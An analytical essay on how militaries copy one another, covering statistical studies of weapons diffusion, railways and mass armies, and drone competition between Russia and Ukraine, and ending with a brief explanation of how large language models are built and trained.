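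The estimates for threat have other weaknesses. A neighbour counts as an adopter if it acquired the weapon within the first ten years, even if it did so after the state in question. France and Germany therefore each count as having a neighbour that adopted the new field gun, although France adopted it first and so cannot have copied Germany. Neighbours may also be allies, and a government that plans to attack may rearm before the war that the data record as a threat. The figures are good evidence that neighbours acquire weapons at about the same time, but weaker evidence that they do so out of fear of each other.

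Studies that compare only states that adopted a weapon leave out those that never did. Some of those states relied on allies or on being remote, and others may have countered the weapon in a cheaper way, which is called offsetting. Studies of adopters alone miss offsetting and tend to find that states differ in how soon they copy rather than in whether they copy.

The data also bear on Sharman's doubt that governments can tell what wins wars. In 103 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, attackers with more advanced arms than their targets won 89 percent of the time, and attackers with less advanced arms won 50 percent. The gap was still about 29 percentage points after allowing for material capabilities. Governments tend to start wars they expect to win, so better arms may not have caused all of this difference. But a government that bought the newest weapons because it thought they helped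 was probably right more often than wrong.

### Railways and the size of armies

Armies can also become alike because they all gain access to the same technology. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012 working paper; revised and published 2014) covers thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, with 443 observations, each for one power in one year of war. The average wartime force grew from about 95,000 in the seventeenth century to 180,000 in the eighteenth, 480,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth.

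Posen traces the mass army to revolutionary France and the rivals that had to match it. If he is right, forces should have grown after 1789. Onorato and colleagues looked for lasting changes in the size of forces after 1789, 1859 (when France first made major military use of railways) and 1970 (when cruise missiles were becoming practical). They found that forces did not grow after 1789, grew by about two million soldiers after 1859, and shrank by about 1.2 million after 1970. Each additional 1,000 kilometres of railway was associated with 32,000 to 44,000 more soldiers, depending on the other variables they included.

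States that expected war might have both built more railways and raised more soldiers, so preparation for war could explain the link between the two. Onorato and colleagues respond by citing the economist Dan Bogart, who found that governments facing military threats tended to nationalise their railways but generally did not build more of them. They also find that their results hold without Germany and Russia, where military planning was most likely to have influenced construction. Excluding the First World War makes little difference either, but excluding both world wars does change the results, so the evidence for railways depends heavily on those two conflicts.

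Railways explain army size better than they explain the share of the population in uniform. When Onorato and colleagues control for the length of track, the estimated increase in army size after 1859 shrinks to about a tenth of its original size and is no longer distinguishable from zero. The increase in the share mobilised falls only from 2.1 to 1.2 percentage points and remains statistically significant, so something besides railways must have let states call up more of their people. Nationalism is one candidate. Using literacy as a rough measure of nationalism, Onorato and colleagues found that higher literacy went with larger armies mainly where railways were extensive.

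The dates on which these powers made conscription universal are also hard to reconcile with quick copying. Onorato and colleagues count conscription as universal if property owners had no exemption and nobody could buy a substitute. By their coding, Prussia adopted it in 1813, Austria in 1868, Japan in 1873 and Russia in 1874. France adopted it briefly in 1793 but permanently only in 1905, Italy in 1907, and Britain and the United States only after entering the First World War. Parliamentary states mostly adopted it later, but Britain and the United States were also protected by the sea.

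Democracies put about 1.3 percentage points more of their population in uniform than other great powers did, a large difference given the twentieth-century average of 3.4 percent, though their forces were no larger. Citizens with political rights may be more willing to serve. Mass mobilisation may also be a cause of democracy, if governments extend the vote to people they need as soldiers, as several did around the First World War. The study cannot show how much threat mattered, since every observation is a state at war.

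### Armed drones and the states that sell them

The clearest effect of regime type in this literature seems to come from the arms market. In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) tracked the worldwide spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019 and found that security threats such as terrorism only partly explained it. Regime type had no significant effect on whether a state pursued armed drones up to 2010, but from 2011 to 2019 non-democracies were significantly more likely to obtain them, because China had begun to export them.

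The United States had long restricted sales of large drones under a 1987 agreement meant to limit the spread of missiles. China was not a party to the agreement and sold drones to governments that the United States had refused. The Foreign Affairs article *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020) names Nigeria, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the states that had used armed drones. All four had bought Chinese models.

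Autocrats probably have no special liking for drones, because the pattern does not appear in the earlier years, but a researcher with data only from 2011 onwards might have concluded that they do. The buyers' forces also became more alike, although none of them had to copy another. Two of the three researchers had previously found that democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programmes. Even for one weapon, then, the apparent link with regime type depends on the period, on how the researcher classifies regimes, and on whether building and buying count as the same thing.

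Very demanding weapons, such as the nuclear arms and aircraft carriers in Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, are hard to study statistically because so few states have them. Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons. About half were democracies at the time, which doesn't support the idea that one kind of regime is much more inclined to build them. But with only ten cases, reclassifying one or two can change a statistical result.

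### Weapons as symbols

The theory of institutional isomorphism holds that states copy what looks modern, so they should buy some weapons that security threats cannot explain. Dana Eyre and Mark Suchman applied this idea to arms purchases in a 1996 book chapter. In *The very model of the major modern military* (1997), Eyre studied the spread of weapons between 1960 and 1990. He compared a modern army to a flag, which every state acquires because states are supposed to have one. He found that the more a country took part in a shared world culture, the more it acquired the standard equipment of a modern military.

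Sociologists usually measure this kind of participation by counting the international organisations a country belongs to. Countries that belong to many are also likely to be richer and to have more allies and suppliers, which all make it easier to buy a supersonic fighter. A better test compares weapons with different symbolic value. A supersonic fighter impresses visitors at a parade, while a slow propeller aircraft is often more useful against guerrillas. If prestige drives purchases, membership should predict purchases of the fighter much better than purchases of the propeller aircraft, even among countries that could afford either.

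Benjamin Fordham and Victor Asal argued in 2007 that states copy the institutions and practices of prestigious major powers. Their argument is about which country states copy, while Eyre's is about a standard that belongs to no particular country. Researchers with a large sample can measure strength and prestige separately, for example by military spending and the number of foreign embassies a state hosts. But the strongest powers usually host the most embassies, so the most informative cases are the rare powers that other states admired more than their strength would justify, or feared but did not admire.

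In *Status inconsistency in non-democratic regimes and the import of major weapon systems*, Johnson and Shreve (2023) consider whether concern for status explains why states regularly import large weapon systems that they do not need for security at home or abroad. Status inconsistency is a mismatch between the standing a state's strength seems to merit and the recognition it gets from others. A government that feels slighted may buy advanced aircraft to be taken seriously.

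A state that buys a weapon outsiders think it does not need may have motives other than prestige. The government may have feared a threat the outsiders overlooked, or it may have wanted to please its officers. Samuel Huntington advised leaders of new democracies to buy new tanks and aircraft for their militaries to keep soldiers out of politics. Hariri and Wingender report that advanced arms make most kinds of regime change less likely but have no such relationship with military coups. Such purchases may therefore not prevent coups, but a ruler could still make them in the belief that they do.

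### Measuring whether rivals grow alike

Hariri and Wingender find that weapons usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last adopters follow. Once a weapon is in general use, any two states are likely to have it, whether or not they are rivals. Researchers therefore have to compare rivals with similar states that are not rivals to show that rivalry makes forces alike.

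Measuring convergence statistically requires a measure of how alike two states' whole forces are. One simple method is to calculate what share of each state's equipment falls into each category, take the smaller of the two shares in each category, and add these up. If one state's equipment is 50 percent tanks, 30 percent artillery and 20 percent aircraft, and the other's is 10, 50 and 40 percent, the smaller shares are 10, 30 and 20 percent, which add up to a score of 0.60. Scores range from 0, when the two forces have no categories in common, to 1, when their shares are identical.

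The following figures are invented to show the comparison.

| | Likeness at the start | Likeness at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of rivals | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| Comparable pairs of non-rivals | 0.55 | 0.75 | +0.20 |
| Rivals' excess | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

Likeness rose by 0.20 among both rivals and non-rivals, so the rivals' excess stayed at 0.05. These figures therefore do not show that rivalry added to convergence. If the non-rivals' likeness had risen only to 0.65, the excess would have grown to 0.15, and rivalry could account for the extra 0.10. The initial excess of 0.05 is not evidence either way, because it might come from earlier copying or from rivals often being neighbours who need equipment for the same terrain.

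The choice of scale can affect the answer. The rivals in this example started 0.40 short of being identical and ended 0.20 short, so they closed half the distance. The non-rivals went from 0.45 short to 0.25, closing 44 percent of theirs. Measured by the share of the distance closed, the rivals converged slightly faster. A difference this small would usually be within the margin of error, but a researcher should still choose the scale before seeing the result.

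Comparable non-rivals are hard to find. They should resemble the rivals in wealth, region and access to suppliers, and they should not be copying the same third country out of fear. That last condition is especially hard to meet if, as Resende-Santos's theory holds, threatened states copy the latest great-power victor. Two states on different continents, each afraid of its own neighbour, would then grow alike without being rivals. Comparing rivals with non-rivals would show no effect of rivalry, even though danger was causing all the copying. Also comparing pairs of threatened states with pairs of safe ones would help to detect this.

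Studies of convergence across many countries can now use the *Distribution of Military Capabilities (rDMC) Dataset* (Gannon 2021), which draws on the yearly survey *The Military Balance* to catalogue more than 18,000 types of military equipment in 173 countries from 1970 to 2014. In *Planes, Trains, and Armored Mobiles* (2023), Gannon explains that researchers can group the equipment at different levels of detail. Two states with different models of tank look identical if the category is "tanks" but completely unlike if the category is the model. Broad categories therefore suit a study of whether rivals build the same kind of force, while narrow ones mostly show who sold equipment to whom.

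*The Army You Have* (Sechser and Saunders, 2010) studies what determined how mechanised armies were between 1979 and 2001, meaning how far they relied on vehicles instead of foot soldiers. This measure distinguishes a state with twenty tanks from one with two thousand, which the date of adopting the tank does not. But two armies can be equally mechanised because they fear each other, because both countries are rich, or because both expect to fight in a desert, so explaining each army's level of mechanisation does not by itself show that rivals are converging.

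### Suppliers, skill and measures of threat

Shared suppliers and alliances can make armed forces look alike for reasons unrelated to imitation. During the Cold War, most members of the Warsaw Pact used Soviet tanks because Moscow supplied them and wanted its allies' armies to work with its own. Hariri and Wingender mention two studies that found fewer arms transfers between countries with different regimes during the Cold War, but not afterwards. Two communist states might therefore have had similar weapons because they bought from the same seller. A researcher who did not allow for this could mistake Cold War trade patterns for a tendency of similar regimes to copy each other.

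Counts of equipment also leave out skill and doctrine. Hariri and Wingender define technology as hardware and record a state as using a weapon once it is in regular service, regardless of how many it has or how well its soldiers use them. Their coding also ignores technological regress. These choices make two centuries of data possible, but the data cannot distinguish a competent army from one that is well equipped but badly trained, like that of Talmadge's coup-fearing ruler.

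Threat is difficult to measure independently of arming. Researchers often measure it by past wars, armed disputes or a neighbour's military strength. But when a state rearms, its neighbour may become alarmed and rearm too, and the neighbour's new strength then appears in the data as a threat that seems to explain the first state's purchases. Measuring threat before a weapon exists removes part of this problem, but two old enemies may already have been arming against each other for decades.

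The usual measure of regime type is just as crude. Hariri and Wingender classify every state as democratic or not, which groups party-states, monarchies and personal dictatorships together. If secure autocrats adopt innovations faster than democracies and insecure ones adopt them more slowly, the average autocracy might look no different from the average democracy. Talmadge's theory suggests that this split among autocrats could occur in organisation and training.

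Arms can also determine which regimes survive. Hariri and Wingender find that in autocracies with less advanced weapons than their wealth would suggest, the chance of democratisation is about 15 percentage points higher a year after a resistance movement begins. In better-armed autocracies the increase is small and indistinguishable from zero. Because poorly armed autocracies are more likely to become democracies, those that remain autocracies tend to be better armed. Comparing democracies with autocracies in any given year could therefore make autocracies look quicker to modernise than they are, and hide democracies' real advantage in adopting new weapons.

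## Observation of a war under way: drones and jamming in Russia and Ukraine

Hariri and Wingender measure the spread of weapons in years, and their data don't cover how well armies use them. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, observers have been able to follow copying month by month, including the training and organisation behind the equipment. Ukraine has an elected government, though martial law has postponed elections, while power in Russia rests with Vladimir Putin. The two armies were alike before either copied the other, because both descend from the Soviet army. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* (2026) reports that both had also been testing small military drones for years before the invasion.

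### First-person-view drones and jamming

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap aircraft, usually with four rotors, that carries a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot watches the camera feed through goggles and steers the drone into its target. Ukrainian soldiers and volunteers began attacking with these drones in 2022, and Russia had them in large numbers about a year later. These dates are approximate because the first drones were improvised. According to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia’s fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025), Russia often copies a Ukrainian idea that works and then raises production.

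The usual defence was jamming. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands or the drone's video, so the pilot loses control or can no longer see where the drone is going. The War Zone's *Russia Now Looks To Be Using Wire-Guided Kamikaze Drones In Ukraine* (2024) reported that by March 2024 both armies were increasingly mounting jammers on vehicles. Pilots moved to frequencies that the jammers did not cover, jammer makers widened their coverage, and pilots moved again. Nobody has published reliable dates for these changes. The changes are also weak evidence of emulation, since any pilot who keeps losing the signal will try another frequency.

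Armies also added physical protection. Unmanned Airspace quotes a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence institute, that describes Russian vehicles and positions protected by netting, metal bars and padding as well as short-range jammers.

### Fibre-optic control

On 7 March 2024 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, published photographs of a Russian FPV drone with a spool holding about ten kilometres of optical fibre. The fibre unwound in flight and carried commands and video, so there was no radio signal to jam. Some anti-tank missiles have trailed wires for decades. *New Stealth Fiber Optic Drones & How to Detect Them* (Mortensen, 2024) reports that a Ukrainian group showed its own prototype eleven days after the photographs appeared. That is very little time to build a drone from a photograph, so the group had probably already been working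 on the same answer to jamming.

Russia was nevertheless first to use the method on a large scale. In August 2024 Ukraine seized part of Russia's Kursk region, where its troops depended on a single road from Sumy. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) describes how Russian fibre-optic drones attacked traffic on that road for seven months, until Ukraine withdrew in March 2025. Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles there than Russia did. The drones worked, but it is unclear how much of the victory was due to them, because Russia had also sent its best drone units and North Korean troops, and an army with one supply road is unusually vulnerable.

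Ukraine took much longer to field fibre-optic drones than to build a prototype. One experienced Ukrainian team received its first ones towards the end of winter, and in March 2025 a Ukrainian commander estimated that one drone unit in ten was using them effectively. In July a Ukrainian captain told Roche that the government had still not organised central production and that units were building their own (*A Revolution in Drone Warfare*, 2025). In August Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, acknowledged that Russia was ahead in quantity and range of use, according to Euromaidan Press (*China’s fiber optics just made Ukraine’s drone advantage disappear*, 2025). Ukrainian production was rising quickly by then. Within months Ukraine had approved more than 80 designs, and by February 2026 one of its units had a model with a range of about 40 kilometres.

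Ukraine took between six months and a year to match Russia's fibre-optic drones, although its engineers understood the method from the start. An engineer told Roche that the difficulty was increasing production, not the design. Ukraine also needed fibre, most of which came from China. Commanders had reasons to hesitate too, because the spool makes the drone heavier, slower and easier to shoot down, and the fibre can snag on trees, or glint in the sun and lead the enemy to the pilot. Lack of information, which Elman and Grauer both treat as a barrier to copying, was not the main obstacle here.

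The first countermeasures against fibre-optic drones were crude. By April 2025, eight months after the drones appeared in Kursk, both armies were hanging tunnels of netting over important roads, and some Russian pilots responded by flying their drones underneath. Soldiers also used shotguns, and Euromaidan Press' *Drone wars* (2024) reports the first known case of an ordinary Ukrainian FPV drone destroying a fibre-optic one in the air.

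Fibre-optic drones did not replace radio-controlled ones. Ukraine's drone command told RBC-Ukraine that they made up 15 to 20 percent of Russian FPV drones (*Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise*). ISW, an American institute that tracks the war, cites a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv that thought Russia had too few trained operators to use more of them.

Both sides have also sought drones that need no human operator. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia Fields Jam-Resistant 50km Fiber-Optic Drones*, the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov expects the search for a counter to fibre-optic drones to push the war towards autonomous ones. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat, which may make it the first of the two to do so. Ukrainian engineers who examined captured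 V2Us found a computer that could recognise targets but no equipment for an operator to control the aircraft.

### Shaheds and interceptor drones

In September 2022 Russia began attacking Ukraine with the Shahed-136, an Iranian propeller-driven drone that flies hundreds of kilometres to a target chosen in advance and explodes on impact. Iran then helped Russia manufacture the drone, under the name Geran, at a factory in Tatarstan. Russia acquired the design by agreement with a friendly state, as Japan had acquired warships from Britain, so it did not need to steal the design or work it out from wreckage.

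Ukraine at first defended its cities partly with heavy machine guns on trucks, which cost far less to fire than anti-aircraft missiles. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, which the retired Australian general Mick Ryan wrote after a visit in October 2025, reports that Russia responded by flying its drones too high for the guns, varying their routes and making them more resistant to electronic interference. Some drones also had jet engines.

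Ukraine increasingly relied on interceptors, which are drones that chase and destroy other drones. It had used FPV drones this way against Russian reconnaissance aircraft in 2024. Within months, some Russian reconnaissance drones reportedly swerved automatically when an interceptor approached. By summer 2025, about a year after Ukraine, a Russian army near Kupiansk had interceptors too. In July 2026, a Ukrainian company demonstrated a longer-range interceptor that uses AI to find and follow Shaheds, according to GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* (2026).

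### Two branches for drones

President Volodymyr Zelensky made the Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of Ukraine's armed forces in June 2024. Russia set up a headquarters for a branch of the same name on 1 March 2025, and officials spoke about it publicly in November. *Russia’s Unmanned Systems Forces Become Wildcard in Moscow’s Military Modernization* (Parfonov, 2026) compares the two. By March 2026 Ukraine's branch had five brigades, nine regiments and twelve separate battalions, and every ordinary brigade kept its own drone battalion. Russia has larger plans, for almost 210,000 people and at least 204 drone battalions inside ordinary brigades and regiments by 2028, but the phase planned for 2026 lacked 77.7 billion rubles (about $900 million) in funding.

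Russian officers studied the Ukrainian branch. A 2026 article in *Military Thought*, the journal that Garthoff used to study Soviet doctrine, describes how Ukraine divides work between its general staff and its drone command. In the Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* (2026), Robert Brovdi, who leads Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, says that the Russians are "effectively copying the existing franchise", though he allows that they have their own experience in some areas. Brovdi benefits from his force being seen as the original, but the shared name, the dates and the journal article still make a strong case for emulation, stronger than the case for most of the equipment.

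### Rubicon and the two Drone Lines

Rubicon, Russia's best-known drone organisation, is older than the country's drone branch. Defence minister Andrei Belousov founded the centre on 2 August 2024 to bring research, purchasing, training and combat under one command. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) describes it as a response to Ukrainian innovation, in part to Ukraine's Drone Line. The link to the Drone Line is doubtful because, by the institute's own dates, Ukraine expanded the Drone Line only at the end of 2024. Belousov may have been responding to the Ukrainian units that later joined the Drone Line.

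Rubicon's detachments attack supply vehicles and Ukrainian drone crews well behind the front, and they train crews from ordinary Russian units. They get drones straight from the manufacturers and report problems directly to them. Rubicon also has a research side, which includes a reverse-engineering group. Its members earn about as much as special forces soldiers.

Talmadge's theory would not obviously predict a unit like Rubicon. Putin had faced an armed mutiny by the Wagner mercenary group in June 2023, and rulers who fear their own soldiers tend to keep units from sharing what they know. Rubicon exists to spread knowledge through the army, though one of its deputy commanders handles political affairs and counterintelligence. Talmadge could answer that the war had become a more pressing danger to Putin than his own soldiers, as the war with Iran did for Saddam Hussein after 1986.

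Russia borrowed the name of Ukraine's Drone Line but used it for a different arrangement. Ukraine's Drone Line consisted of five regiments and brigades that reinforced the front, and it aimed to extend the drones' kill zone beyond the enemy's forward troops from ten kilometres to fifteen. Russia's 2nd Combined Arms Army adopted the title in summer 2025 for a scheme that divided work among its existing crews. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia’s Drone Line Experiment* (2026) explains that the army split 32 kilometres of front into 18 sectors. Ten covered the first five kilometres beyond the Ukrainian line, and eight covered supply routes from five to ten kilometres beyond it. The crews in the deeper sectors received 560 drones a day, and Rubicon attacked anything further back. The larger force to which this army belonged soon adopted the scheme with 60 sectors, while other Russian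 armies tried their own versions.

Ukraine also copied Russia. During 2025, Russia's Rubicon prioritized killing Ukrainian drone crews. In January 2026, Syrskyi said he had ordered special units to find and destroy their Russian counterparts, according to Forsal's *Wojska bezzałogowe jak całe Wojsko Polskie. Kijów straszy dronową eskalacją*. Ukraine had already used elite crews, but it now made hunting Russian drone crews a separate task.

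| Method | First side to use it | Other side's version | Lag | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV attack drones | Ukraine, 2022 | Russia, 2023 | About a year | Jammers on vehicles, spreading by early 2024 |
| Fibre-optic control | Russia, at scale from August 2024 | Ukraine, best units from about February 2025, more widely from mid-2025 | 6 to 12 months | Nets over roads by April 2025 |
| Interceptors against reconnaissance drones | Ukraine, 2024 | Russia, by summer 2025 | About a year | Automatic evasion, within months |
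| Separate drone branch | Ukraine, June 2024 | Russia, headquarters in March 2025 | 8 months | Russian plans for a larger force |
| Units dedicated to hunting drone crews | Russia, 2025 | Ukraine, ordered in January 2026 | About a year | Ukrainian attacks on Rubicon bases in 2026 |

Both countries made the mistake of building elite drone forces with people taken from ordinary units. Ukraine filled its Drone Line with the best pilots from ordinary brigades, which left those brigades weaker for a time. Russia's Rubicon grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to 5,000 a year later, partly by taking crews from ordinary units, and lowered its standards to do so. Neither country had to copy the other to do this, since any army that builds an elite force quickly has to find the people somewhere.

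### Volunteers, rewards and state orders

Ukraine's drone industry grew out of volunteer workshops and small firms. It had fewer than ten manufacturers in February 2022 and more than 500 by 2026, according to Grey Dynamics' *Ukraine's Drone Economy*. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025), who interviewed soldiers, officials and civilians, describe speed, scale and urgency as the industry's main features. Units work closely with the firms that supply them. They also earn points for successful strikes and can spend them on drones and other equipment, so successful units can choose more of what they want and firms whose drones fail lose customers. Something like Waltz's selection therefore operates on Ukraine's manufacturers, though the state itself survives.

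This freedom causes problems. Grey Dynamics reports corruption, which wartime secrecy makes easier. Ryan found Ukraine using dozens and perhaps hundreds of drone models, which complicates training, repairs and supply, whereas Russia had standardised on a few. In UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber-Optic Drones Be Stopped*, a Ukrainian soldier complained that Russian fibre-optic drones were better because an arms industry produced them, while Ukraine depended on individuals and volunteers.

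In Russia, as in Ukraine, some new drones come from volunteers and civilian engineers rather than the state. The first fibre-optic drone that Russia deployed in quantity came from a project founded by Aleksey Chadaev, a political scientist turned volunteer. Bondar describes a similar origin for the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone. Civilian engineers and volunteers experimented in what she calls garages, and the state paid for mass production once the drone had worked in battle. Private drone schools then taught the use of new models faster than the army's own schools could. War on the Rocks points out that some of the Russian volunteer organisations have close ties to the Kremlin, so they are less independent than Ukrainian ones.

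Ukraine and Russia differ most clearly in what they do after a design has worked. Ukraine lets many units and firms develop it in different directions, while Russia chooses a few versions and builds them in bulk. GIS Reports calls this a "structural, even a cultural, divergence". The divergence sometimes affects how the drone itself is built. Wiggins (2026) notes that Russian technicians fill the hollow core of the fibre spool with explosives, whereas Ukrainian engineers put electronics there.

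Russia has since made its system more centralised. A defence ministry directorate buys most drones for the new branch, and in April 2026 a Russian military blogger claimed that the directorate would stop issuing them to all front-line units. Shafiro, Young and colleagues (2026), in *러시아 공세 작전 평가, 2026년 4월 14일*, an assessment for ISW, expect central buying to make drones more uniform, but say it could also weaken the direct contact between soldiers and makers that helped Rubicon.

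Regime type may partly explain these different routes, but it cannot easily explain who was ahead. The reported lead changed within seven months, while neither country changed its form of government. In October 2025 Ryan reported, from conversations with Ukrainian commanders, that Russia had moved slightly ahead both in drones and in learning from battle. Some of the people he spoke to blamed Ukrainian bureaucracy. By May 2026 the Kyiv Independent (2026) was reporting that Ukrainian drones had begun to outperform Russian ones at every level.

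Ukraine had also expanded its attacks on supplies between 35 and 300 kilometres behind the front, and Justin Bronk of RUSI told The Independent that strikes deep inside Russia had helped by drawing air defences away from the front (*How Ukraine’s new drone tactics are causing chaos for the Russian army*, 2026). Rubicon, which had done much to cut Ukrainian supply lines, now had to help protect Russian ones. In September 2026 Russia withdrew Rubicon units from northern Donetsk after heavy losses, according to the Ukrainian corps that fought them (Kyiv Independent, *Ukrainian forces strike elite Russian 'Rubicon' drone unit in occupied territory*, 2026).

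Ukraine had also persuaded Elon Musk in February to disable the Starlink terminals that Russian forces were using. Starlink is a satellite internet service that Ukraine had relied on since the start of the war. Russia had obtained terminals through intermediaries and was mounting them on Molniya drones by December 2025. It had copied a Ukrainian advantage but could not make the essential part itself, so the company that made it was able to cut Russia off. Ukraine is exposed to the same risk. In November 2026, unexplained restrictions on Starshield, the military version of the service, threatened Ukraine's campaign against Russian supplies.

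Both armies buy many parts from the same foreign industries, which partly explains why their drones are similar. Ukraine gets much of its optical fibre from China. Russia has a fibre plant at Saransk, which Ukraine attacked in spring 2025, but works with Chinese firms on spools. Despite sanctions, more than half of the 705 AI components that Bondar counted in captured Russian drones came from American companies, while fewer than 9 percent came from Chinese ones.

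### Fast feedback and doubtful numbers

Drone pilots have many cases to learn from, unlike the governments that Sharman thinks are misled by having too few. They make thousands of attacks a week, watch most of them on video and can examine the enemy's wreckage, much as players in the Berlin experiment could see what their rivals did and earned. Ukrainian officers told Ryan that a new method of getting through air defences might work for only a week or two before the other side adjusted.

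An army with fast feedback learns which drone hits a truck, but it learns much less about what hitting the truck achieves. Sharman's doubt still applies to that second kind of learning. In autumn 2025 Russia concentrated about 1,700 drone crews and several Rubicon detachments in the sector that included Pokrovsk. They made it very hard for Ukraine to supply its troops, and Russia took most of the city, but it did not break through.

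The videos also give a biased record. Units publish their successes, and Ukrainian units have another reason to document strikes because they earn points for them. Ryan warns that analysts get much of their data from drone units that are constantly seeking resources. Sutea's evidence that Russian fibre-optic attacks were concentrated in Kursk comes from videos that Russian war bloggers released, so it partly reflects what the bloggers chose to show.

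Claims about accuracy are no more reliable. The head of a Ukrainian drone company told Roche that Ukrainian drones hit their targets 80 percent of the time and Russian ones only 25 percent, but the company was selling a competing drone. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, in *Drone Warfare in Ukraine*, judged that Russian fibre-optic drones seemed to be more accurate.

Drone production figures often mix actual output with capacity. Australian Army Research Centre's *Drones in Modern Warfare* puts Ukraine's output at about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. It calls this a 900 percent rise, but the increase is 900-fold. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine’s Drone Innovations* (2025) puts Ukraine's capacity at 10 million a year, but the institute is Ukrainian and wants the United States to learn from Ukraine's industry. For Russia, Parfonov gives an estimated capacity of 19,000 FPV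 drones a day, or nearly 7 million a year. On these numbers, neither country has an obvious lead.

Ukrainian military intelligence has given two very different estimates of Russia's long-range drone production. Its officers told Ryan in October 2025 that Russia could build about 35,000 Shaheds a year, or 96 a day. Three months later Syrskyi cited the same service's estimate of more than 400 long-range drones a day. Production may have risen, and the second figure may include decoys and other types, but neither would normally quadruple the total so quickly. The larger figure deserves particular caution because Ukraine needs foreign air defences and so has reason to stress the threat.

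Loss figures can change when they are repeated. On 30 November 2026 Brovdi claimed that his forces had inflicted more than 20,000 casualties that month, but UA.News' *Unmanned aerial systems killed more than 20,000 Russian soldiers in November* (2026) reported them all as deaths in its headline. Two days later UA.News' *New Record* (2026) gave his command's breakdown of 7,354 killed and 12,671 wounded. No independent body has confirmed either number. Russian claims can have even less support. The governor of Novgorod, the region after which Chadaev's drone is named, said fibre-optic drones had destroyed more than $300 million of NATO-supplied equipment, but CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia’s Battlefields* notes that the Russian report of his claim gave no evidence.

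The dates of first use are more trustworthy than the totals, because a captured drone proves that the enemy has that type, whatever either government says. It may still have been in use for months before anyone found it.

### The American Shahed and other copies

The United States also copied the Shahed. Its version, LUCAS (Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System), has a similar shape and purpose. The maker, the Arizona firm SpektreWorks, had earlier built an imitation Shahed as a practice target. The Pentagon displayed LUCAS in July 2025, nearly three years after Russia first used the Iranian drone in Ukraine, and gave its price as about $35,000, far less than a cruise missile costs. American forces sent a squadron to the Middle East that December and first used the drone in combat at the end of February 2026, against Iran.

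Here the strongest military power copied a much weaker enemy that had won no major war. The case shows that a government can recognise a useful weapon without admiring the army that invented it, but one drone does not refute Resende-Santos's theory, which concerns whole military systems. The United States was slow, given how much money it had and how little technical difficulty it faced. KSE Institute blames a procurement system built for complex weapons that take many years to develop. Ukraine's example seems to have helped. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Guerrilla Drone Warfare Is Spurring a US Military Shift* reports that in March 2025 the Pentagon ordered prototypes of long-range attack drones from four American companies, two of which were working with Ukrainian manufacturers.

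Fibre-optic drones have spread further and to less conventional buyers. Sutea lists Sudanese militias, Mexican cartels and the Chinese army among those reportedly adopting them, and RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) adds Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. Horowitz's theory fits this pattern well, because the drone costs little and a small group can use it without reorganising. Adopting a weapon that a cartel can adopt demands almost nothing of a state, so the drone's spread cannot show whether democracies or dictatorships are better at copying.

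## Comparing the design and training of American and Chinese AI models

Researchers can study an open-weight AI model much as Ukrainian engineers can take apart a captured Russian drone, because its developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Most leading Chinese developers have released models this way and described them in technical reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the size, design and training data of their best models largely secret. Google has confirmed that Gemini models use a mixture of experts, a design explained below, but has not disclosed their size. Any comparison is therefore partial, because researchers have to compare some of China's strongest models with American open-weight models that are mostly weaker than the ones American companies sell.

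### How language models work

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in text containing trillions of tokens. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, called supervised fine-tuning, and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The training recipe is the sequence of data, objectives and methods used throughout this process.

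DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, introduced a popular form of reinforcement learning called GRPO in 2024. The model writes several answers to one question, and GRPO rates each answer by subtracting the group's average score from its score and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer is rated (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Older methods needed a second large model to estimate how good an answer ought to be.

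### Mixture of experts

A "dense" transformer uses every parameter for every token. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the router scores every expert, keeps the highest-scoring few, and converts their scores into weights that add up to one. If it keeps two experts with scores of 2 and 1, their weights are e²/(e² + e) = 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer adds their outputs in those proportions.

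This lets a model have many parameters without using them all on each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them, or about 3 percent, per token. This reduces computation but not memory requirements, since all the parameters still have to be in memory.

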